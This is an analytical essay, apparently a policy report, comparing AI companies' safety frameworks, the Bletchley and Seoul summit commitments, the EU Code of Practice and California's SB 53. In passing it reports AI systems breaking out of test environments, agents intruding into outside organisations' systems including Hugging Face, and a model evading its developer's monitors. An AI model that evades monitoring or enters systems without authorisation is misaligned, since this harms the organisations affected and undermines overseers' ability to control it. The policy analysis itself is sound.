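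One advantage of Cohere's approach is that it covers harms that researchers have studied in depth but that the capability thresholds described above leave out, such as an applicant losing a job because of a biased summary. Cohere also recognises that a safeguard can cause harm, while the other frameworks treat refusal mainly as protection. For example, if a model refuses more often to summarise résumés that aren't in English, the refusals disadvantage those applicants.

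Cohere's argument about evidence was stronger in February 2025 than it is now. Since then, OpenAI's Astra has found previously unknown software flaws and broken out of hardened systems in tests. Dangerous hacking ability is therefore observable and meets Cohere's own standard. These results don't settle the question of biological weapons, where the steps after getting information still matter a great deal.

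The argument about context holds only while the model stays in the setting it was deployed for. Cohere lists model theft among the risks it guards against, and the customer's rules for employees would not stop a thief, or an employee determined to ignore them.

Cohere's test for release is also narrow. Its "bright line" is that a new model must show no significant regressions compared with earlier ones. This should stop a product from getting noticeably worse, but a new dangerous ability is an improvement in what the model can do, not a regression. Small declines can also accumulate. If the company regarded a one-point rise in the percentage of harmful answers as insignificant, ten successive versions could add ten points without any of them crossing the line.

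Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to its chief scientist. Customers may run their own tests before they deploy a product. When they run a model on their own systems, Cohere can't see what happens and expects them to monitor it. Customers therefore have a larger role than outsiders do in most frameworks, though the job applicants have none.

Other critics think the frameworks focus too narrowly on risks supported by evidence. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, including early versions of Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's. They object that a list of foreseeable dangers is not an estimate of total risk, and they want companies to quantify even the risk from dangers nobody has thought of yet. They argue that covering 99% of weaknesses might succeed 1% of the time against a system that is good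 at finding them. Google DeepMind still derives its levels from the main foreseeable paths to harm, so the objection applies to its current framework.

Cohere could fairly call such a number speculation. But a company that leaves out a danger until the evidence improves is also making an estimate, because it acts as if the danger were small enough to ignore. Collman and colleagues' argument is stronger where a mistake would be irreversible, though Cohere is more persuasive where attention to hypothetical disasters takes staff away from harms they could fix now.

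The table sets the four definitions side by side. The entries for causes are inferences from what each company tests and requires.

| Company | Feared harm | Assumed cause | Responsible party | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; society losing its ability to manage AI | Abilities that an attacker exploits, or that a misaligned model uses | Unnamed internal bodies | Acceptable remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels |
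| Meta | Specific catastrophes, and the failure of testing or monitoring | A model that contributes substantially to a threat scenario | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Safeguards that reduce risk to "moderate or lower" |
| xAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Malicious users, weak safeguards and bad tendencies in the model | "Risk owners" inside the company | Risk tiers that the framework doesn't set out |
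| Cohere | Discrimination, harmful content, insecure code and data breaches | Flawed training data, insecure systems and misuse | Chief scientist, together with customers | No significant regression from earlier models |

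## The UK summits, the Seoul commitments and the turn to security

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Cohere have different ideas of what the danger is, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 all four promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks". Anthropic had published the first such document only eight months earlier. The idea spread so quickly largely because the British government took it up.

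### A proposal, a policy and a guidance document

METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy came out. It proposes that a developer state which model abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until the protections improved. The two main examples are a model that helps people make biological weapons and a model that can acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. In both, the danger comes from an ability, and the developer can contain that danger with security, monitoring and restrictions on use.

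METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Either side could accept a policy that halted development only when tests found dangerous abilities. METR acknowledged that such a policy works only if the tests are accurate. The policy also offers little to anyone worried about harms that tests of a model's abilities don't detect, such as those from how employers might use it.

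METR did not think voluntary commitments would be enough, and it had designed these policies for companies rather than policymakers. On 26 October it reworded the passage saying this because some readers worried that it would seem to offer the policies as a substitute for regulation. The next day, the British government published guidance that listed the same idea first.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) sets out nine practices, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". The government called model capabilities "the key driver of risk", a causal claim that the guidance doesn't argue for. If it is right, it makes sense to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. But the guidance also recommends testing for bias and discrimination, which depend a lot on who uses the model and for what decisions.

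By this time, METR, the UK government and AI developers could each cite another for support. METR's proposal cited a speech by Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, as an example of people discussing responsible scaling. The government had asked leading companies to describe their policies in the nine areas, and seven did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea and hoped that all frontier developers would adopt it. The government wrote that its list included practices that some developers were "already implementing". Only Anthropic had published a full policy on capability scaling, which it had done five weeks earlier.

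### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The declaration treats everyday harms and frontier risks differently. The countries called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important" and welcomed the work on them in existing forums. They also identified "particular safety risks" at the frontier, which come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". These worried them most in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Only the frontier risks got their own agenda, with a research network and further summits.

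The countries gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, mainly through testing and evaluation. The declaration sets no consequences for developers who fail to meet it, and it only encourages them to be open about their plans.

The organisers had a reasonable case for a narrow agenda. They argued in the guidance that a very small number of companies pose the highest risks, and that imposing the same measures on everyone else would stifle innovation. The declaration adds that frontier capabilities are not fully understood and that many of the risks cross borders. A two-day meeting that included both the United States and China also needed a subject they could agree on. The government told Parliament that attendees found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but also discussed the wider effects on society (Parallel Parliament,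 2023).

### Who was invited, and what counted as safety

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a "broad and inclusive discussion". *AI policymaking as drama*, by the technology policy scholars Powell and McKelvey, gives a different account. The study, published in *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, a special issue edited by McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), draws on the two scholars' own experience of AI consultations in Britain and Canada. It treats policymaking as theatre, with stages, roles and people left offstage. Powell and McKelvey set aside Bacchi's approach and ask who gets to speak rather than what a proposal implies.

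Powell and McKelvey describe a British debate that moved from ethics in the 2010s to risk and safety by 2023, with each change favouring different experts. One of them had worked on JUST AI, a project that covered subjects such as racial justice, disability and the environmental harm of AI, and often seemed disconnected from what policymakers were discussing. By their account, the summit brought together many industry representatives, a handful of senior politicians and selected academics, but very few of Britain's civil society groups. Large-scale threats and "doomsday" scenarios dominated the early discussion. The AI Fringe, a parallel series of events organised by a research consultancy, covered work, access rights and public accountability.

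This fits the declaration's treatment of everyday harms, but the evidence about the summit itself is thin. Powell and McKelvey were not invited, and they neither counted the guests nor interviewed the organisers. They also write that the declaration called for AI safety institutions, but it mentions only public-sector capability and a research network. People excluded from the main event could still have influence. Powell and McKelvey trace a trade union bill on AI and employment rights to the Fringe, while they suspect that the declaration may have had a negligible effect on British regulation. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) instead analysed the role of ideas in policy, and also found that a sense of crisis and of a threat to humanity had changed Britain's approach.

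Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objected to the summit's use of the word "safety". In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argued that AI companies' methods have little to do with safety engineering. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power study a whole system, including its operators and setting, because reliable software can still contribute to an accident. For example, a model that summarises patients' notes might pass every test and still do harm if busy nurses stop reading the originals.

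Dobbe also thought that a "safe frontier model" was a contradiction in terms. If software can be put to almost any use, nobody can specify everything it should and shouldn't do, so nobody can sign it off as safe. He expected certification to fail too, citing an American peanut company that retested contaminated peanuts until they passed and whose products killed nine people.

His criticism has held up only in part. He denied that these models' inherent risks had anything to do with their capabilities, which is hard to maintain after Astra's results in hacking tests. But he was right that testing the model isn't enough. OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face, the kind of organisational failure safety engineers look for.

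### What the companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set risk thresholds, explain its safeguards, give staff the responsibility and resources to carry out its safety policy, and be open about all of this. In the extreme case, each committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

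The Seoul commitments define thresholds as the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They do not specify who decides this, but the rest of the paragraph implies that the company does. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. If a Californian company's model harmed people in Kenya, the Kenyan government would have no assured part in setting the threshold, although Kenya had joined the Bletchley Declaration.

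The commitments don't define "severe" or list any threat models, which probably made it easier for such different companies to sign. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the agreement to set "red lines" for dangerous development. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was encouraged by the growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias. Both could endorse the same text, although it requires thresholds only for severe risks. For "societal risks", the companies promised to prioritise research.

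The commitments ask for much the same things as the British guidance of the previous October, but the wording differs.

| | UK guidance, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A menu of options | A voluntary promise with a deadline of February 2025 |
| Setting thresholds | Consult outside stakeholders, including governments | Take input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate" |
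| Checking thresholds | Observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met one | It "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached one |
| Telling governments | When a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment | Share further details with trusted actors "as appropriate" |
| Stopping | Prepare to pause if the agreed safeguards are missing | Don't develop or deploy if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold |

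The duty to stop became firmer as it turned from a suggestion into a promise, but the arrangements gave outsiders less ability to see whether it applied. A company may also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgment too, at least initially.

Governments took on two tasks themselves. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on research. Neither task gave governments the power to overrule a company's threshold. Later that year, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung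 observed in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) that no universal standard of acceptable risk existed, so each developer chose its own.

There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of them had not given the new British AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024. The magazine asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

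Even so, the Seoul deadline probably explains much of the increase in published frameworks. Alaga and colleagues knew of four in 2024, and METR counted twelve in March 2025, just after the deadline. Six of the original signatories were still missing from METR's list that December: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

A commentary published at the time, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, summed up the commitments as a promise to "make responsible scaling policies" and expressed concern that few people would check what the policies contained. It also expressed disappointment that the commitments didn't mention scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) or the risks of companies using AI internally to develop more AI. The companies did promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, but only "as appropriate" before and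 during training.

The duty to stop has since weakened, because Anthropic and Meta relaxed their rules on pausing in 2026. Both changes fit poorly with what the companies promised in Seoul. But the signatories had also allowed themselves to change their approaches as long as they explained the changes publicly, and nobody is responsible for deciding when a change breaks the promise.

### From safety to security

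Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad remit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute soon hired an Oxford neuroscientist, Chris Summerfield, to lead its work on societal impacts.

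On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes the institute's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

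Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". That doesn't match the institute's 2023 remit, which named bias, though it may be true of how the staff spent their time. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism of the change, including from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

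Ten days later, Kyle said in a statement to Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. Dividing the work in this way is defensible, but neither programme, as he described it, includes the pre-release testing of frontier models for discrimination that the 2023 guidance had recommended.

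The February announcement also narrowed the source of harm to people. All its examples have a human culprit, and it doesn't mention loss of control. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI "against our institutions". In the later statement and letter, he brought loss of control back, warning that risks might also come "from the models themselves". The difference affects the choice of safeguards, because police work and user checks can help against criminals but do little about a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

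The same announcement included a partnership with Anthropic, which hoped its Claude models could help government agencies improve public services. The government would therefore be testing the models of a company whose products it might come to rely on, a conflict of interest the announcement doesn't address.

The AI Security Institute's work in 2026 is much broader than the announcement suggested. In mid-2026, its listed research areas included alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience, as well as cyber misuse and safeguards. "Human influence" covers the ways AI might change people's views and reduce their autonomy. The institute has published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*, whereas OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework.

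The AI Security Institute's recent publications cover the same range. In February, it described a way to measure how much models help with fraud and cybercrime. In May, it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. It also funds research on misalignment, and its *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even when they try to. Loss of control has thus stayed on the agenda, described in terms of security. Bias and discrimination don't appear among the research areas listed above, so the institute seems to have kept to the announcement on those topics.

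Work on loss of control still lags behind work on misuse. The AI Security Institute wrote in an early 2026 job advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, that risk models for AI agents, including those for loss of control, were "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological weapons. Developers therefore have less to base a loss-of-control threshold on.

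## The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks but kept the power to decide which risks were intolerable. The European Union has since written a similar duty into law in the AI Act, which gives a regulator the power to question how companies carry it out. Pham and Davies had already studied the Act with WPR.

### AI as opportunity and threat

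In *What problems is the AI act solving?*, Pham and Davies (2024) began with the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which sorted AI systems into tiers by risk. To find out what made this approach seem reasonable, they also read AI policy documents that the Commission and its High-Level Expert Group on AI had published since April 2018. They coded the documents in several rounds, returning to Bacchi's questions throughout.

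Pham and Davies found two problem representations. The first is that Europe has too little AI, which it needs to be productive. A 2020 white paper, for example, promised gains for "the competitiveness of European industry". The second is that some AI threatens the rights of European citizens. These conflict, since a rule that protects rights may also slow the spread of AI. Pham and Davies argue that the idea of risk reconciles them. If the danger lies in certain identifiable uses, such as screening job applicants, the law can restrict those uses and encourage the rest.

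Pham and Davies also examine how the documents portray Europe as an exceptionally trustworthy maker of AI and its citizens largely as market participants. They ask whether migrants' rights count and whether the policy considers AI's effects on the rest of the world.

According to Bacchi's long summary, the study acknowledges that it left out industry, the media, national governments and civil society by covering only European policy documents. The documents also end in April 2021, before legislators added rules for general-purpose models, and those rules identify a different source of danger.

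### Systemic risk

A general-purpose model doesn't fit well into tiers based on use, because the same model can screen job applicants and write computer code. For the most advanced models, the Act relies instead on the concept of systemic risk, which has three elements:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
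2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example through products that other firms build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Twice the data would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^25, well above it.

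The threshold measures the size of a training run, so it covers large models whether or not they are dangerous. It also becomes outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

The second element fits the market-oriented policy that Pham and Davies describe. If a company's model helped rig an election in Kenya but had no effect in Europe, this would be hard to call a systemic risk under the Act, however serious it was. The first element probably excludes more risks, as the Code of Practice shows.

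### Four named risks and an open list

The Code, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. The Georgetown research centre CSET described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

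The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
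- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It first lists possible risks within the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and non-human welfare. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

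When a company's open-ended search identifies a systemic risk beyond the four named ones, the company must write scenarios for it, test for it, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable, much as it does for those four. It must also tell the regulator how it searched.

The Code is more open to slow harms than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Speed and irreversibility strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but the Code doesn't require them. It also lets a company use other criteria when measurable capability tiers don't suit one of the additional risks. A gradual loss of workers' bargaining power might therefore qualify as a systemic risk, though it would probably fail OpenAI's criteria. The Code includes economic security among its examples, and perhaps only very capable models could replace enough workers to cause such a loss.

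The Code lists discrimination by name, but a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced abilities and drop it from its list of risks, because even a small, cheap model can rank women's job applications lower than men's. The same argument applies to sexual images of children, another of the Code's examples, because less advanced image generators can produce them.

Other European rules cover some of what the Code leaves out. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual explicit images applies from 2 December 2026. The Commission had already opened an investigation of X over its Grok tool in January, under a different law. But the amendments that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which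 include recruitment tools, to December 2027. Until then, a rejected job applicant has to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection laws.

The company itself decides whether a candidate risk is systemic, and each risk it classifies as systemic adds work, so the four named risks probably take up most of the effort. OpenAI's public summary of its framework for the Code covers only those four, although one company is weak evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four as risks that providers must address, so a company that found no such threat should at least expect to be asked why.

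The Code gives fundamental rights a firmer place in its rules on serious incidents. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU duties that protect those rights, the company must report it within 15 days of learning of that involvement. The deadline is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A discriminatory model could therefore cause a reportable incident without having been assessed for discrimination beforehand.

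### Who judges a risk acceptable

The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges that the risks meet them. For each of the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss an ability and safeguards may fail.

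However, the company has to justify this judgment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. The company sends the Office its full framework within five business days of approving it. For each model, it also sends a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office doesn't have to rely on a summary score.

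The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or sometimes up to 15 business days later, so the Office doesn't approve models in advance. The Code also doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. If one company accepted a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and another only 0.01%, the Office could challenge the first company's reasoning but couldn't say that the company had exceeded a limit in the Code.

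The Code does more to separate duties inside the company. A company can comply by putting a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products in charge of monitoring risk, and having a board committee or independent body oversee the process. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has a central role in the final decision. The Code doesn't forbid this, but under this arrangement the chief executive would at least have a colleague whose job didn't depend on releasing the model.

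Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company may go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also go without them if the model resembles one already assessed.

### Comparison with existing models

For a given risk, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there is no other sign of a material increase in risk. The company may then skip the outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update its report every six months.

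This saves companies from repeating the same tests on near-identical models. The company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including access to its weights if another company made it, so a rival's closed model will rarely qualify. But a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without going through the full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company may also disregard minor increases in ability. A new model that has passed its own assessment can become the next reference, so small increases could add up without an outside evaluation unless the company or the Office noticed the trend.

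The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense as a defence against theft, because a thief could download the more capable model instead. It also avoids a problem with Meta's word "uniquely", because it doesn't count a rival's closed model, which the owner can still withdraw.

The exemption goes too far, though. The same commitment includes sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems and checks against sabotage of its training. These are still needed even when a better model is available on the internet.

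Unlike OpenAI's voluntary framework, the Code has no clause that lets a company relax its safeguards because a competitor is careless. A company might still try to include marginal risk in its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify this to the Office.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models to evaluate them and require a company to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm adds that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail.

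The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euractiv, describes questions about preventing people or other AI systems from stealing models, access for outside evaluators, how companies responded to the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. A separate set of requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

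None of the reported questions is about discrimination, mental health or anything else on the open list. This supports the suspicion that the named risks take priority, but only weakly, because the requests themselves aren't public.

Pressure grew after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems over the summer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October, Commission vice-president for technology Henna Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had questioned both companies about these incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

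Legal experts are asking how far the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in the future.

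The Code covers a model's whole life, including development. It requires a full assessment just before the model goes on the market. Before that, it requires only lighter tests at chosen points, unless those tests or an incident show that more is needed. A company could therefore follow this timetable and still have a model break into someone's servers months before the full assessment.

The Office may also have too few staff to check what companies tell it. The Code's chairs wanted 100 staff in the AI safety unit, according to a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before the enforcement powers took effect, reported that 40 staff were working on AI safety.

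### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal duties under the EU's Code and California's SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains in place, and OpenAI still calls it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has a definition of the risks it should address that it wrote to satisfy the law, in addition to the one it chose itself.

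| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers, the upper two close to High and Critical |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers, the upper two close to High and Critical |
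| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category, no threshold | Covered, but no tiers |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for AI self-improvement; related abilities are Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but no tiers |

OpenAI again covers manipulation, thirteen months after it removed persuasion from its voluntary document. The law is very probably the reason, since the Code makes covering this risk compulsory.

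OpenAI's definition is narrower than the Code's in one respect. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other "coordinated campaigns", all of which have an organiser. The Code also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, and long conversations in which people can't detect that a model is influencing them. A companion app that slowly changed its users' views would fit the Code's wording better than OpenAI's.

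Restoring the category has brought little visible protection. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in "the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. The section on manipulation refers to a "risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release. That is reasonable for influence operations, which a company can often recognise only once accounts start behaving alike, but OpenAI was already investigating such operations when it dropped the persuasion category.

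This also fits poorly with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four named risks and allows other criteria only for additional risks. The published document is a summary, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the requirement in the full version it gives the AI Office.

For loss of control, OpenAI's legal document adds tiers for evading oversight, which describe in advance some signs that the company's own methods of supervision are failing. A model reaches the second tier if it does work broadly equivalent to an expert's and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

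The Code calls for a high-level description of the safeguards that each tier requires, but the public summary contains only a general promise to match safeguards to a model's abilities and not to deploy it if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The summary doesn't specify what OpenAI must do about a model like GPT-6 Astra, which could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in tests and is at least close to the second tier.

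Some of the Code's duties also come out softer in OpenAI's wording. The Code normally requires outside evaluators, while OpenAI "may solicit" input from external experts. The Code excuses a company from its six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, but OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities and requires the change to be material. If OpenAI gave an unchanged model access to a bank's payment system, it would have to update its report under the Code's rule, but perhaps not under this part of its own. (Elsewhere it does promise to consider an update if a new use materially increases the risk.)

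Under the legal framework, a regulator can also question OpenAI about these gaps, with powers that critics of the voluntary document lacked. If the AI Office decides that manipulation needs tiers, it can demand an explanation and, if it finds a breach of the Act, fine the company.

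## California's SB 53 and the American laws and bills around it

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets a threshold for catastrophe in people hurt and dollars lost, and lets each developer decide how much of that risk to accept. The EU's Code of Practice sets no such threshold, but it lets a regulator challenge a company's view of which risks are acceptable.

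### The parts of the definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a harm that meets four conditions:

1. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
2. It arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident, a frontier model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.
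4. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of the model materially contributes to the harm.

The law specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, so a developer must decide whether a 1-in-100,000 chance of 51 deaths is "material".

Under the third condition, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the clause about helping people doesn't mention cyberattacks. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step to cut off a city's power, and 60 hospital patients died, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, even though help for human hackers is one of the dangers that company frameworks cover most often.

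SB 53 also expressly excludes some risks. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, provided the other source isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). The developer can point to a textbook, for example, but not to a competitor's chatbot. This avoids the problem with Meta's word "uniquely", because the standard doesn't weaken each time a competitor releases a dangerous model.

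Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If the armed forces lawfully used a model in an operation that killed thousands, the deaths would not count. The act also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. A model with a trillion parameters would reach this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller firm that trained such a model must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

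Size is a rough proxy for danger, since a small model that learned from a large model's answers might be nearly as capable after far less training. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

### Three invented cases

If a model gives someone expert help in making a nerve agent, and he releases it in a railway station and kills 51 people, the attack meets the definition. If ten people who have never met get the same help and each kill 40, their attacks kill 400 people in total, but none meets the definition unless its deaths and serious injuries add up to more than 50.

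The law doesn't define "incident". A lawyer could argue that ten attacks using the same model are one incident, but that argument is weak if the attackers, places and dates all differ. A better argument is that the definition concerns risks rather than events, so a developer that knew of nine such attacks could hardly call a larger one unforeseeable.

In the next case, a model acting on its own tricks investors out of $900 million. The law covers "theft by false pretense", but the loss is $100 million below its $1 billion threshold. A second, separate fraud of the same size would bring the total to $1.8 billion, but neither would qualify because the losses must come from a single incident. A single $1.1 billion fraud would qualify if the model acted without meaningful oversight, but not if people ran the scheme and used the model only to write the messages. SB 53 would probably treat many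 small scams as separate incidents, whereas Meta's framework would add them together.

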